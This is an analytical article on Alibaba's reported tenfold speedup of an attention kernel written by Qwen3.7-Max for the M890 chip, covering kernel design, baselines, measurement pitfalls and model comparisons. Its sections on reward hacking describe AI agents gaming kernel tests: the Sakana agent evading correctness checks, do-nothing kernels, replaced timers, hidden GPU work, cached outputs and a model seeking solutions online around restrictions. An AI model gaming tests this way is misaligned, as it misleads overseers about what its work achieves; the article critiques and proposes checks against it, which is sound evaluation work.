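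If each token has its own block, four blocks load the same stored prefix. With the Llama example's dimensions and a prefix of 32,768 tokens, the four blocks read 512 MiB per layer, while a single shared read would load 128 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes). At the A100's speed, the four reads take 268 microseconds and the shared read takes 67.

The combined block has to keep a separate partial output for each of the four tokens, but this takes little extra storage. For one head, four partial outputs of 128 numbers take up 2 KB at four bytes each, compared with 32 KB for a tile of 64 keys and values. The tokens differ only in which of the new tokens they may attend to. The first attends only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on up to four, for a total of 10 permitted pairs. The block can handle these pairs separately, without checking permissions in the long prefix.

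Combining the tokens also reduces the number of blocks. In the example with 8 heads and 9 chunks, four tokens would take 288 blocks if processed separately, but take 72 when combined. That is still enough for 36 cores, but without Split-K there would be only 8 blocks. Giving each token its own block may therefore have been a sensible early choice, because it kept more cores busy, even though it repeated reads. Once Split-K provided enough blocks to occupy the cores, the model could combine the tokens and share the reads.

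In the last three hours, the speedup rose from 8.50x to 10x, a gain of only 18%, although a fourfold cut in traffic could in principle make a memory-bound kernel four times as fast. If a share f of the running time was spent reading the prefix, and the redesign cut this part to a quarter, the new running time would be 1 − f + f/4 of the old one. The reported speedups put this ratio at 8.50/10 = 0.85, so f = 0.2. On this simple model, only a fifth of the time before the redesign was spent on reads that sharing could cut by the full factor of four.

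The chip's cache is one likely reason. When four blocks read the same chunk at about the same time, the first may load it into a cache the others can use, so much of the 512 MiB may never have come from main memory. Yi and colleagues note that the shared cache on Nvidia's chips allows this kind of partial reuse, limited by its size and bandwidth. Short prefixes in the test would also have held the average down, because the launch and the merge take up more of the time when the prefix is short. The model may also have lost part of the gain in other ways, for instance by making each block slower.

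PAT, a paper from Tianjin University, also reports a larger reduction in memory traffic than in time. Its kernel groups queries from requests that begin with the same text into one block. It read 4.1 to 7.5 times less of the cache than FlashAttention. It cut attention time by an average of 53.5% compared with several leading kernels, a speedup of about 2.2 times.

Engineers had also shared reads among the new tokens of a single request before, which is simpler. A block in vLLM's *triton unified attention* can process several query tokens over their common prefix, and a parameter sets how many. Fireworks AI's *Kernel optimization for MiniMax M3 on NVIDIA Blackwell* applies the same idea to a model in which each query attends only to selected parts of the cache. The kernel loads each selected part once, then processes all the queries that attend to it.

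SGLang's reference may already have shared these reads. In vLLM's prefill kernel, each block processes a group of new tokens, and four would easily fit into one group. If the reference works the same way, the final redesign, like the changes to memory allocation and copying, removed a weakness that only the model's version had.

### Where the advantage over the reference came from

The named changes explain only part of the tenfold advantage. Split-K is the best candidate, because a Triton kernel that launches one block per request and head would leave much of the chip idle on small batches. In the illustrative case, filling the idle cores gives at most a 4.5-fold speedup, so another factor of about 2.2 would have to come from elsewhere. The unexplained part would be larger on batches big enough to occupy all 36 cores without splitting.

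Lower launch overhead could account for some of the speedup, especially on short prefixes, where Ringlein and colleagues found that launching a Triton kernel can take longer than running it. Triton's compiler may also produce poor code for the M890, as it did for some kernels on Meta's MTIA chip. A kernel written directly in a CUDA-like language would avoid that problem. Tuning tile sizes and loading patterns could also have contributed, and might explain the slow gains in the middle of the run.

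Ringlein and colleagues made similar changes when they improved their own Triton kernel by hand. Qwen3.7-Max was working on an unfamiliar chip, and it may have recalled the changes from published code or found them by trial. The CUDA function names suggest that the programming interface, at least, was familiar.

Apart from the number of cores, 36, nothing in the four changes is specific to the M890, and the same redesign would make sense on an Nvidia GPU. Whatever the model learned about the chip itself, such as which tile sizes suit its fast memory or how its cores load data most efficiently, would be in the parts of the run that neither the chart's labels nor the newsletter explains.

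## Whether the tenfold speedup was soundly measured

A speedup is the reference kernel's running time divided by the new kernel's, so a slow reference raises the figure just as much as a fast new kernel does. The figure also rises if the new kernel skips some of the work and still passes the test.

### The quality of the baseline

SGLang's Triton kernel was a sensible reference for correctness because it defines what Extend Attention has to compute. It is harder to judge as a baseline for speed, because Alibaba has not said whether anyone had tuned it for the M890, for instance by trying different tile sizes, or whether it ran with settings meant for Nvidia's GPUs.

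The tenfold figure limits how good SGLang's kernel can have been. The hardware imposes a minimum time on every workload, and the model's kernel can't have beaten that minimum if it did all the work. SGLang's kernel took ten times as long on average, so it ran at no more than a tenth of the speed that the M890 allows, and at even less if the model's kernel also fell short of the limit. That is slow, but Ringlein and colleagues' first Triton kernel was also several times slower than necessary.

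Early software for chips other than Nvidia's can leave a lot of room for improvement. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) tracks the performance of one of Alibaba's own models on an AMD accelerator under SGLang. With each user receiving 40 tokens a second, output per chip rose from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second between 20 February and 19 May, a factor of 19. The chip stayed the same, and the gain came from three additions to AMD's kernel library and from spreading the model over two or four chips instead of eight.

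T-Head had tuned attention kernels for at least one of its chips. In its *SDK release note* for version 1.4 of the PPU development kit, Alibaba Cloud reports making FlashAttention up to 85% faster on the Zhenwu 810E, the M890's predecessor. Its *inference-xpu-pytorch 26.01* describes SGLang packages from January to March 2026 that contain two generations of FlashAttention and the attention libraries FlashInfer and FlashMLA. Alibaba Cloud labelled its build of FlashAttention in another SGLang package as specific to PPUs.

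None of these documents mentions the M890, which T-Head introduced only in May. Still, T-Head probably brought over attention code it had already tuned when it launched this chip for serving language models. Someone who starts SGLang on a chip with tuned attention code might never run the Triton kernel. According to SGLang's *attention backend* guide, SGLang tries to pick the fastest version of attention for the hardware when the user doesn't choose one. However, some versions don't work on every chip or with every form of token drafting, so Triton may have been the only option for Alibaba's test.

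Results from Tencent's engineers suggest how much a speedup depends on the baseline. LMSYS reports that the engineers' kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, was up to 4.21 times as fast as a Triton version on an Nvidia H200. On another Nvidia chip, the engineers compared it with the best kernel from either SGLang or vLLM, and it was on average 1.08 times as fast in one configuration and 1.21 times as fast in another.

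A single setting can have a large effect on a measured speedup. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model tries to write kernels that beat PyTorch. The usual comparison leaves off a fast mode for matrix multiplication that users can turn on with one line of code. On the problems of medium difficulty, the same GPT-5.5 kernels averaged 1.67 times PyTorch's speed in the usual comparison and 0.88 times with the fast mode on. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware anyway, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed, so the model could beat a properly configured baseline in some cases.

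### Distance from the hardware limit

A better yardstick for a kernel is how close it comes to the fastest time the chip allows. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, calculate that time as

T_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

The first term is the time the arithmetic would take at full speed, and the second is the time it would take to move the necessary data to or from main memory. For a memory-bound kernel, the second term is larger. Dividing it by the measured time gives the share of peak memory bandwidth that the kernel put to use:

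share = necessary bytes / (running time × peak bytes per second)

A tenfold speedup can leave a kernel close to the hardware limit or far from it, depending on how slow the kernel was at the start. On a chip that reads 2 terabytes a second, reading the Llama-sized cache of 134 MB takes at least 67 microseconds. A kernel that improves from 800 microseconds to 80 goes from 8% of peak bandwidth to 84%, and nobody can make it much faster. If it instead improves from 8,000 microseconds to 800, it goes from 0.8% to 8%, and a good engineer could probably still make it several times faster.

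Lin and colleagues used agents to optimise all 235 problems in their benchmark, then compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its remaining distance from the limit. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10 on logarithmic scales. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch and still took more than ten times the minimum time.

Lin and colleagues combine the limit with a baseline in a single score:

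S = (T_base − T_min) / ((T_kernel − T_min) + (T_base − T_min))

A kernel scores 0.5 if it only matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. A weak baseline can inflate this score too. The kernel that improved from 8,000 microseconds to 800 would score 0.92 despite using 8% of the bandwidth. If the baseline took 100 microseconds instead, the same kernel would score 0.04. To address this, Nvidia's team scores kernels against ones that agents have already optimised, rather than the plain PyTorch code that defines each problem.

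*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a Chinese accelerator, testing kernels for Huawei's Ascend 910B2. It grades each running time on a scale between an ordinary PyTorch baseline and a limit calculated from the hardware for that test case.

Alibaba gave no such share for the M890 run, although it could probably calculate one. The PPU development kit can report memory bandwidth utilisation and cache hit rates, and includes a profiler that reads the chip's hardware counters. The model profiled its kernels during the run, so the number may have been in its profiling output.

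### What the average leaves out

One advantage of a geometric mean for speedups is that equal gains and losses cancel out. If a kernel is twice as fast as the reference on one workload and half as fast on another, the geometric mean is 1, while the arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests an improvement.

But the geometric mean gives every workload the same weight, however long it runs. Speedups of 4, 10 and 25 have a geometric mean of 10. Suppose the reference takes 8 milliseconds on the first workload and 1 millisecond on each of the others. The new kernel then takes 2, 0.1 and 0.04 milliseconds, so the total falls from 10 milliseconds to 2.14, a speedup of only 4.7. If the speedups of 4 and 25 were swapped, the geometric mean would still be 10, but the total would fall to 0.67 milliseconds, a speedup of 15.

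The model's known changes don't show which case is closer to the truth, because splitting the prefix among the cores helps most when the prefix is long, and removing waits for the host helps most when it is short. The speedups for each prefix length and batch size would show this, but Alibaba published only the average.

The choice of tests matters as much as the weighting. In the earlier example of a kernel that loses 60 microseconds per call to the host, removing the delay gave a speedup of 1.9 on a long prefix and 15 on a short one. The geometric mean would be 3.2 if the test had three long prefixes and one short one, and 8.9 if it had one long prefix and three short ones. An honest tester could choose either mix, and only data on real users' requests would show which is more representative.

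The average also depends on what the timer includes. For its KernelBench tests, Alibaba Cloud used CUPTI, an Nvidia interface that can record how long each kernel runs on the GPU. A timer like that would have missed two of the model's main changes on the M890, preallocating buffers and removing synchronous copies, because both mostly save time outside the kernel. Both changes appear in Alibaba's chart, which suggests that the script timed the whole call, including the host's part.

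That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it may exaggerate the benefit to a server that records its launches and replays them. Suppose the reference takes 200 microseconds to launch and 50 to run, and the new kernel takes 5 to launch and 20 to run. A launch time of 200 microseconds is within the range that Ringlein and colleagues measured for Triton. The new kernel is then ten times as fast when called one at a time, but only about 2.5 times as fast when the server replays its launches and avoids nearly all the launch time.

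Short kernels are also hard to time reliably. According to Alibaba Cloud, its PPU firmware adjusts the chip's frequency between 200 MHz and the maximum according to workload, temperature and power use. A kernel that starts on an idle chip may therefore look slower than it is. Lin and colleagues lock the frequency during tests, while Gao and colleagues first run a heavy calculation to raise it. T-Head's software also lets users lock the frequency.

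Another problem is that repeated runs can make a kernel look faster than it would be in practice, because part of the KV cache may still be in the chip's fast shared cache from the previous run. In the Llama example, one layer's keys and values for 2,048 tokens take up about 8 MB and would fit easily in an A100's 40 MB cache. In a real model, data from other layers would usually have replaced them. Nvidia's benchmark therefore overwrites 256 MB of memory before every timed run. Alibaba has not said how its script handled clock speed or caching.

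### Passing a test without doing the work

A model rewarded or scored on speed may exploit a flaw in the test script instead of finding a faster method, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A model that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will keep a faulty one if it passes the tests with the best time.

One of the best-known flaws involved leftover memory. KernelBench's script used to run the reference first and then the new kernel, which could receive the same piece of memory for its output, still filled with the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output, or nothing at all, would then pass. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write CUDA kernels, fixed the flaw by running the new kernel first. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group behind the benchmark, lists do-nothing kernels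 among common hacks. In other cases, models wrote a real kernel but never called it, or just called an existing library.

Other hacks make the timing wrong. In Nvidia's tests, some agents' code saved the answer it computed during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Some agents replaced the timing function with their own. Others put the work in a separate GPU queue that the timer didn't measure. *RealisticTritonBench* explains that in this last case the timer measures little more than the launch, and a later correctness check can still pass because the work has finished by then.

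Some kernels run but are correct only for the test's inputs. Zhang and colleagues found one that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If an input had the same shape as the test data, the kernel returned it without doing any computation, and it passed with a 374-fold speedup.

Weak test data can also hide errors in attention kernels. If a script fills the queries, keys and values with random numbers between 0 and 1, as KernelBench's standard test does, and uses a prefix of 32,768 tokens, the softmax weights are roughly equal. Every output is then close to the average of 32,768 random numbers, which is 0.5 give or take about 0.002. The tolerance that Zhang and colleagues use for 16-bit kernels allows an output near 0.5 to be wrong by about 0.015, so a kernel that ignored the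 cache and wrote 0.5 everywhere would pass, as would one that read only half the prefix. A tester can catch both by giving one stored token a key that matches the query far better than the others, because the correct output is then close to that token's value.

### The Sakana episode

The best-known case of mistaken kernel speedups dates from February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent it said could make code 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups Sakana had measured in-house. According to Clark (2025) in the newsletter *Import AI 401*, a Twitter user found the problem after looking through some of the published kernels. The agent had discovered a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

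By 24 February, Sakana had admitted the fault in a statement, which the news site Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company acknowledged that combining language models with a search for faster programs can also find ways to trick the test.

Sakana's researchers later published a stricter test. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that they found false speedups of 50 to 120 times in some kernels, which, for example, stored outputs for particular inputs or made assumptions about a model's weights. When the researchers excluded the affected tasks from a set of 200, the average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. So the agent had produced some real improvement, but much less than the headline figure.

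Alibaba tested its own system to get the tenfold figure, as Sakana did for its first figures. Sakana had released its kernels, and an outsider found the exploit within days by reading them, but nobody outside Alibaba can read the M890 kernel.

### Audits and stricter benchmarks

Later studies show how common the problem is. Lin and colleagues ran their optimising agents on Nvidia's benchmark and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Shetty and Jain (2025) saw a growing number of cases in GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software. Some models tampered with the test environment or removed features to fake a gain. Shetty and Jain now have GPT-5 examine each patch that passes the tests, with several votes per patch.

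Zhang and colleagues measured how much stricter testing changes the results. They tested seven models on KernelBench, keeping the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. They then turned on PyTorch's fast mode for the baseline and added hidden correctness tests with the inputs tripled, divided by 100, or negated. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected another 2.4%.

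Few hacks seem to have survived these tests. Two language models separately reviewed the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. The researchers inspected those six and found that four were hacks and two were legitimate. Careful testing followed by code review therefore seems able to remove most of the false results, although the two language models may share blind spots.

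In that study, each model wrote its kernels without seeing any test results. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which tests it failed can adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The M890 run had 432 rounds of feedback, and the evaluation script was in the workspace, so the model could presumably read it. Even without a deliberate shortcut, a kernel may become tuned to the few prefix lengths and batch sizes in the script and do worse on others.

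*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines this kind of repeated optimisation in thousands of sessions with three leading models, including some sessions on GPU kernels. The researchers judged the code on realistic tasks they had held back. The central danger they describe is that an agent raises its score on a test that takes little compute while the code's real performance stays the same or gets worse.

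Gao and colleagues use held-back tests on Huawei's chip as well. Developers can see 20 test cases for each operation, and the organisers keep another 80 hidden for the official ranking. A correct kernel gets credit for speed only if the evaluation software can trace the work to that kernel running on the chip. So the tools for a stricter test exist outside Nvidia's ecosystem too.

### Checks on Alibaba's run

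The M890 speedup looks more like real engineering than a trick, based on what Alibaba has published. It grew over many hours, whereas the fake ReLU kernel's 374-fold speedup came from a single shortcut. Alibaba's chart also lists ordinary changes that should make an attention kernel faster. But these changes may not account for the full factor of ten, and a partial shortcut, such as skipping a small part of a long prefix, could go unnoticed among real gains. The preallocated buffers are ambiguous too, because reusing memory between calls is normal practice only if the kernel recomputes the contents each time.

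Alibaba took precautions against hacking in its separate KernelBench tests. It ran each problem in an isolated container and used GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting to look for possible hacking. Using another developer's model makes this check somewhat more independent.

The company also used Qwen3.7-Max to look for cheating in a training run that rewarded a model for solving software engineering tasks. The Decoder describes a chart showing that, over 86 hours, Qwen3.7-Max reviewed records of 13,952 attempts and made 11,196 test calls. It flagged 1,618 cases of suspected cheating and wrote 13 new detection rules. If each case came from a different attempt, about 12% of the attempts were flagged.

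Most of the published examples involve looking up the answer. During training, the model tried to get around restrictions and find the correct solution on GitHub, and some of the new rules covered copying outside source files or downloading a finished patch. Rules like these would catch a model that copied someone else's attention kernel, but not one that returned stored results or skipped part of the prefix. Alibaba Cloud describes the flags as accurate but gives no false-alarm or miss rates.

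Alibaba hasn't described any check for reward hacking in the 35-hour run itself. The model fixed incorrect results along the way, so the script must have included some test of correctness. That test may have been thorough, and someone at Alibaba may have reviewed the final code, but Alibaba mentions neither hidden tests nor a review. The following checks would settle most of the open questions.

| Check | What it would reveal |
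|---|---|
| Test new prefix lengths, batch sizes and values, with one stored token that outweighs the rest | Whether the kernel is correct beyond the original test and reads the whole prefix |
| Run the new kernel before the reference, with fresh inputs each time | Whether it relies on leftover or stored results |
| Time it from a separate process that waits for all work on the chip to finish | Whether it hides work from the timer or alters the timer |
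| Compare its output with a 32-bit calculation | How much accuracy it gives up for speed |
| Publish running times and the share of peak bandwidth for each workload | How far it is from the hardware limit |
| Run a tuned Triton kernel and T-Head's own attention code on the same workloads | How much of the speedup comes from a weak baseline |

Other developers already publish some of this information. For a kernel that decides which subnetwork each token goes to, Tencent's engineers reported both the speedup and the largest error relative to Nvidia's 32-bit library. That error was 0.00177, compared with 0.06464 for the library's own faster mode, so the kernel did not gain its speed by dropping to that mode's lower precision.

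The most realistic test would be to run the kernel inside SGLang while it serves a complete model. *RealisticTritonBench* takes this approach and argues that it guards against stored results, hidden work and altered timers. A wrong attention kernel would probably make the model's answers worse, and postponed work would still delay the next token.

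## How other models did on the same task

Alibaba also gave the kernel task to four other language models, which Alibaba Cloud says ran "under identical conditions". Three come from other Chinese developers: GLM 5.1 from Z.ai, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek V4 Pro from DeepSeek. The fourth, Qwen3.6-Plus, is an earlier Alibaba model. The last column of the table, based on hourly figures in China AI Dispatch, shows when Qwen3.7-Max passed each model's final result.

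| Model | Speedup over the reference | Running time (reference = 100) | When Qwen3.7-Max passed this speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10.0x | 10 | |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.3x | 14 | Between hours 5 and 32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0x | 20 | Between hours 2 and 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.3x | 30 | Between hours 2 and 5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.1x | 91 | In the first two hours |

A slow reference kernel inflates all five speedups, but it doesn't affect the ratios between them. Let Rᵢ, Qᵢ and Gᵢ be the running times of the reference, Qwen3.7-Max's kernel and GLM 5.1's kernel on workload i. The ratio of the two geometric means over n workloads is

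(∏ Rᵢ/Qᵢ)^(1/n) / (∏ Rᵢ/Gᵢ)^(1/n) = (∏ Gᵢ/Qᵢ)^(1/n)

Because the speedups were all measured against SGLang's Triton version, their ratio compares the models' kernels directly. Qwen3.7-Max's kernel was about 1.4 times as fast as GLM 5.1's (10/7.3), however badly the Triton version suited the chip. The results also suggest that the Triton version was easy to improve on, since three models from outside Alibaba made it at least 3.3 times as fast.

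The list includes no American models, and Alibaba doesn't explain why it left them out of the M890 task. It had access to some, since it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a separate kernel benchmark and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check for cheating there. The comparison therefore shows a lead over other Chinese models, but not how the best American models of May 2026 would have done.

### The stopping rule

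A session ended when a model replied to the harness five times in a row without a tool call. Alibaba Cloud says the models that stopped early had concluded they could make no more progress. That may be right, but a model can also end a session this way by writing a final summary and waiting for approval, or by writing its tool calls in a format the harness doesn't recognise.

The agent software's developers chose the limit of five and could have set it higher, but the model's replies determine when a session reaches it. So a Hacker News commenter was only partly right to object that the model deserves no credit for continuing because the software decides when to stop.

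All the models used the same harness in the M890 test, but the others may have been less well prepared for it than Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba trained Qwen3.7-Max on the same tasks in many different harnesses. In a chart that The Decoder describes, its scores on office and agent tasks changed little from one harness to another, while those of Qwen3.6-Plus varied more.

Under the rule, the final speedup depends on both how well a model optimizes the kernel and how long it keeps working. Qwen3.7-Max had reached 5.37x after five hours. If its session had ended then, it would have finished just ahead of Kimi K2.6 and well behind GLM 5.1. At hour 32 it had reached 8.50x, enough for first place but only 16% faster than GLM 5.1's kernel. GLM 5.1 improved its kernel faster than Qwen3.7-Max if it reached 7.3x in ten hours, but more slowly if it took 35. Alibaba hasn't reported how long the other models worked,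 how many kernel evaluations they ran or which stopped early.

Repeated runs with equal budgets would show whether a model stopped too early or could not improve its kernel further. The harness could answer every idle reply with a request to continue, and record each model's best speedup after 50, 100, 200 and 400 kernel evaluations. A model that had only stopped too early would then catch up.

The comparison also depends on how each model's work is limited. Giving every model the same number of hours favors those that write quickly, because they can test more versions, while giving each the same number of evaluations favors those that reason longer before each test. A company deciding which model to buy would learn the most from a comparison at equal spending.

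Testers could also swap the models' kernels, either giving GLM 5.1 the 8.50x version to see whether it finds the last redesign or letting Qwen3.7-Max continue from GLM 5.1's final version. This would show whether a model had chosen a poor design early or lacked the skill to improve a good one.

Persistence is useful when someone leaves an agent working overnight, but a developer can supply much of it by having the harness keep prompting the model. It is much harder to make up for a model's lack of kernel knowledge that way.

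### What one score per model can support

How much a single speedup per model can prove depends on how much the results vary between sessions, which Alibaba hasn't reported.

Suppose, for illustration, that about two thirds of a model's sessions end within a factor of 1.5 of its typical speedup, and that the logarithms of the speedups follow a normal distribution. Two equally good models would then often get quite different results from one session each. The first would trail the second by at least as much as GLM 5.1 trailed Qwen3.7-Max about 29% of the time. The chance of trailing by at least as much as Kimi K2.6 did would be 11%, compared with 3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro's deficit and less than 0.01% for Qwen3.6-Plus's.

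On this assumption, one session per model is enough to conclude that Qwen3.7-Max is better at the task than Qwen3.6-Plus, and probably better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not enough to rank it above GLM 5.1. Testers would need about nine sessions of each model, with the same average gap, to reduce the 29% to 5%. If sessions usually ended within a factor of 1.1 of each other instead, one session of each would reduce it to about 1%.

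A fair comparison also requires that Alibaba treated all the models alike. If it reported the best of several sessions for Qwen3.7-Max and a single session for each of the others, the lead would be weaker evidence that Qwen3.7-Max is better at this task.

### Engineering or search

Alibaba Cloud credits the result to reasoning that stayed coherent over more than a thousand tool calls, and to the model's use of feedback from the chip instead of memorised knowledge about it. By the company's account, the model worked like a performance engineer, measuring a kernel, finding what was slowing it down and choosing a change to fix it.

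A commenter on Hacker News described the run much more simply, as a language model writing 432 variants of a kernel and finding the fastest. Another called this brute force. Others compared it with genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a population of candidates, keep the best and repeat. Someone replied that the changes here were not random.

Blind search would have had little chance with so few attempts. A kernel with six adjustable settings and four options for each has 4,096 possible combinations, even if its structure stays the same. Random edits to a program also rarely compile, let alone give correct results.

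The last improvement came in the final three hours, which is mild evidence that the model wasn't just trying unrelated variants. If all 432 versions had been independent attempts of similar average quality, each would have been equally likely to be the fastest. At the average pace, the model tested about 37 versions in those three hours, so the chance that the fastest was among them would have been only about 9%.

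A more plausible kind of search uses the model's knowledge to propose sensible variants and the test to choose among them. Selection can greatly improve a model's results, but only if the model sometimes writes a good kernel. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, measured what repeated attempts achieve without feedback. On problems that combine several operations, DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch in 4% of cases with one attempt and in 37% with the best of 100. But it never wrote a correct kernel for any of 34 variants of convolution, an operation common in image models, even with 100 attempts at each.

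Feedback helped even with far fewer attempts. Ouyang and colleagues also let a model see its test results and profiling data and revise its kernel several times. With this feedback, it beat PyTorch on 72% of the same kind of problems, up from 36%.

The order of the code changes on the M890 fits the engineering account, because sharing prefix reads made more sense once Split-K had given every core enough work. But a search that always starts from the best version so far could have produced the same order. Qwen3.6-Plus's low score shows that a model needs more than the same tests and feedback to succeed, although Qwen3.6-Plus may also have stopped after only a few attempts.

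In the same Hacker News discussion, a developer described using Claude Opus 4.7 to speed up the mathematical core of a prediction tool. Over about an hour, the model repeatedly rewrote the code, checking the compiled instructions and the processor's hardware counters to see whether each change had worked. The developer estimated that the same work could have taken several days by hand.

In the M890 run, the model most likely made informed changes and relied on the tests to reject the ones that failed, as human engineers do. Alibaba could measure how much diagnosis contributed by repeating the task without the profiler, so that the model learned only whether each kernel was correct and how long it took. If the final speedup stayed near 10x, diagnosis from profiles would have mattered little.

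### Whether the model and chip were adapted to each other

China AI Dispatch argues instead that Qwen3.7-Max led because the model and the M890 were adapted to each other in a way that no outside model can copy. According to the newsletter, Qwen3.7-Max trained on T-Head hardware throughout its development, while DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on Nvidia's H100s and so reached only 3.3x. It gives no source for either training claim.

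Alibaba Cloud describes the M890 as a platform the model had never seen during training, and the newsletter repeats this. The two statements could both be true if Alibaba trained the model on earlier T-Head chips. But a model doesn't learn how to program a chip by being trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights using text and practice tasks, and the calculations are essentially the same on any accelerator. A model would learn about T-Head's chips only if its training material included code, documents or kernel tasks for them.

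That remains possible, because Alibaba's statement clearly excludes the M890 but may not exclude material about its predecessor, the 810E. Alibaba could also have designed the M890 to suit its own models, but this wouldn't explain the lead. All five models optimised the same operation on the same chip, so any hardware feature that makes attention faster was available to all of them.

The other scores also count against the newsletter's argument, which compares Qwen3.7-Max only with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM 5.1, from a company with no known part in designing the M890, wrote a kernel 73% as fast as Qwen3.7-Max's. Qwen3.6-Plus, an Alibaba model released a month earlier, barely improved on the reference. If a close connection with T-Head were the main advantage, Qwen3.6-Plus should not have come last.

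### How unfamiliar the chip was

The CUDA function names in Alibaba's chart suggest that the model could program the M890 much like an Nvidia GPU, and T-Head's software is designed to allow this. Alibaba Cloud's *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*, a programming guide for the 810E, describes that chip's software as fully compatible with CUDA. The software organizes work into threads, blocks and grids, as Nvidia's does, and each block has its own fast shared memory. The guide's first example is CUDA code that adds two lists of numbers and runs on the 810E without changes. Programmers still have to recompile their code, because programs compiled for Nvidia's chips don't run on a PPU.

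According to Alibaba Cloud's compiler guide, *编译器使用指南*, the PPU compiler accepts CUDA code up to version 12.9 and converts commands for nvcc, Nvidia's compiler, into its own. By default it uses the label sm_80, Nvidia's name for the A100's generation. It also accepts most instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language.

But the compatibility has limits. The compiler ignores some hints about which data to keep in the cache and rejects others with an error. Kernels that launch other kernels fail when they run, as do some newer instructions that the hardware lacks. A model that copied a fast H100 kernel from memory could easily run into these problems, and they may have caused some of the compilation failures that Qwen3.7-Max fixed.

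Neither guide names the M890. The compiler guide covers the 810E and a second, unnamed chip design. But T-Head would have had little reason to drop CUDA compatibility in the 810E's successor, and Alibaba Cloud's *training-xpu-pytorch 26.04*, the release notes for a newer package, lists support for CUDA 13.0.

The model also had plenty of related code to learn from. CUDA made up only 0.073% of The Stack v1.2, a large public collection of code, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is one reason models from early 2025 made so many mistakes in CUDA code. Even so, there is probably far more public CUDA code than public code written specifically for PPUs. T-Head has public copies of SGLang, PyTorch and the FlashAttention library on GitHub, which any developer could have used as training data.

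Chen (2026) reports in *From Single Cards to Full Systems* that T-Head released SAIL, its software stack for Zhenwu chips, as open source on 18 July, two months after Alibaba announced the run. The release was meant to make it easier for developers to move away from CUDA, according to TNW's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC*. Alibaba could have trained a model on SAIL's code before the release, when its competitors could not, though it hasn't reported doing so.

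The model mainly had to discover how the M890 performs, such as which tile sizes suit it. Learning this from measurements is real adaptation to new hardware. But Alibaba's claim that the model generalised to an architecture it had never encountered would be stronger if the chip had also required an unfamiliar programming language.

### Results on KernelBench Level 3

Alibaba also tested the models' kernel writing on Nvidia hardware, using Level 3 of KernelBench, its most complex part. Ouyang and colleagues divided the benchmark's 250 problems into three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication, and Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations. Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures, including the image-recognition network AlexNet and the small language model MiniGPT.

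Each problem starts with a working PyTorch program, and the model can choose which parts to rewrite. In the original test, the researchers checked each new version on five random inputs. Their main measure is the share of problems with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds a threshold p:

fast_p = (1/N) Σ 1(kernel i is correct and speedupᵢ > p)

Here N is the number of problems, and the expression after the sum sign equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With p = 1, a kernel only has to be faster than the baseline, so one that is 1% faster counts as much as one that is ten times as fast.

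PyTorch can provide two baselines. Its eager mode runs operations one by one as the program reaches them. With torch.compile, it analyses the program first and can combine several operations into one kernel, which usually reduces memory traffic. In early 2025, no model that Ouyang and colleagues tested beat torch.compile on more than 4% of the Level 3 problems with one attempt per problem.

Each of Alibaba's models worked as an agent on one H100, with up to 500 tool calls per problem. Qwen3.7-Max's kernels had a median speedup of 1.98x over eager PyTorch and were faster than torch.compile on 96% of the problems.

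| Model | Problems faster than torch.compile, out of 50 | Speedup on the M890 task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 (98%) | Not reported |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 48 (96%) | 10.0x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40 (80%) | 5.0x |
| GLM 5.1 | 39 (78%) | 7.3x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27 (54%) | 3.3x |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 24 (48%) | 1.1x |

The two tests rank the five Chinese models in the same order, except that GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 swap places. Only five of the 120 possible orderings come this close to a given order, counting an exact match. This agreement supports the broad ranking on the M890 more than a single speedup per model could, although Alibaba ran both tests.

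On KernelBench, which ran on an Nvidia H100, Qwen3.7-Max beat torch.compile on 21 more problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. DeepSeek should have done better there if it fell behind on the M890 because it was trained on H100s. Qwen3.7-Max also improved on Qwen3.6-Plus on Nvidia's hardware, from 24 problems to 48. These results weaken the case that Qwen3.7-Max did well because of its ties to T-Head. A general improvement in writing and testing kernels would explain both results without any special knowledge of Alibaba's chip.

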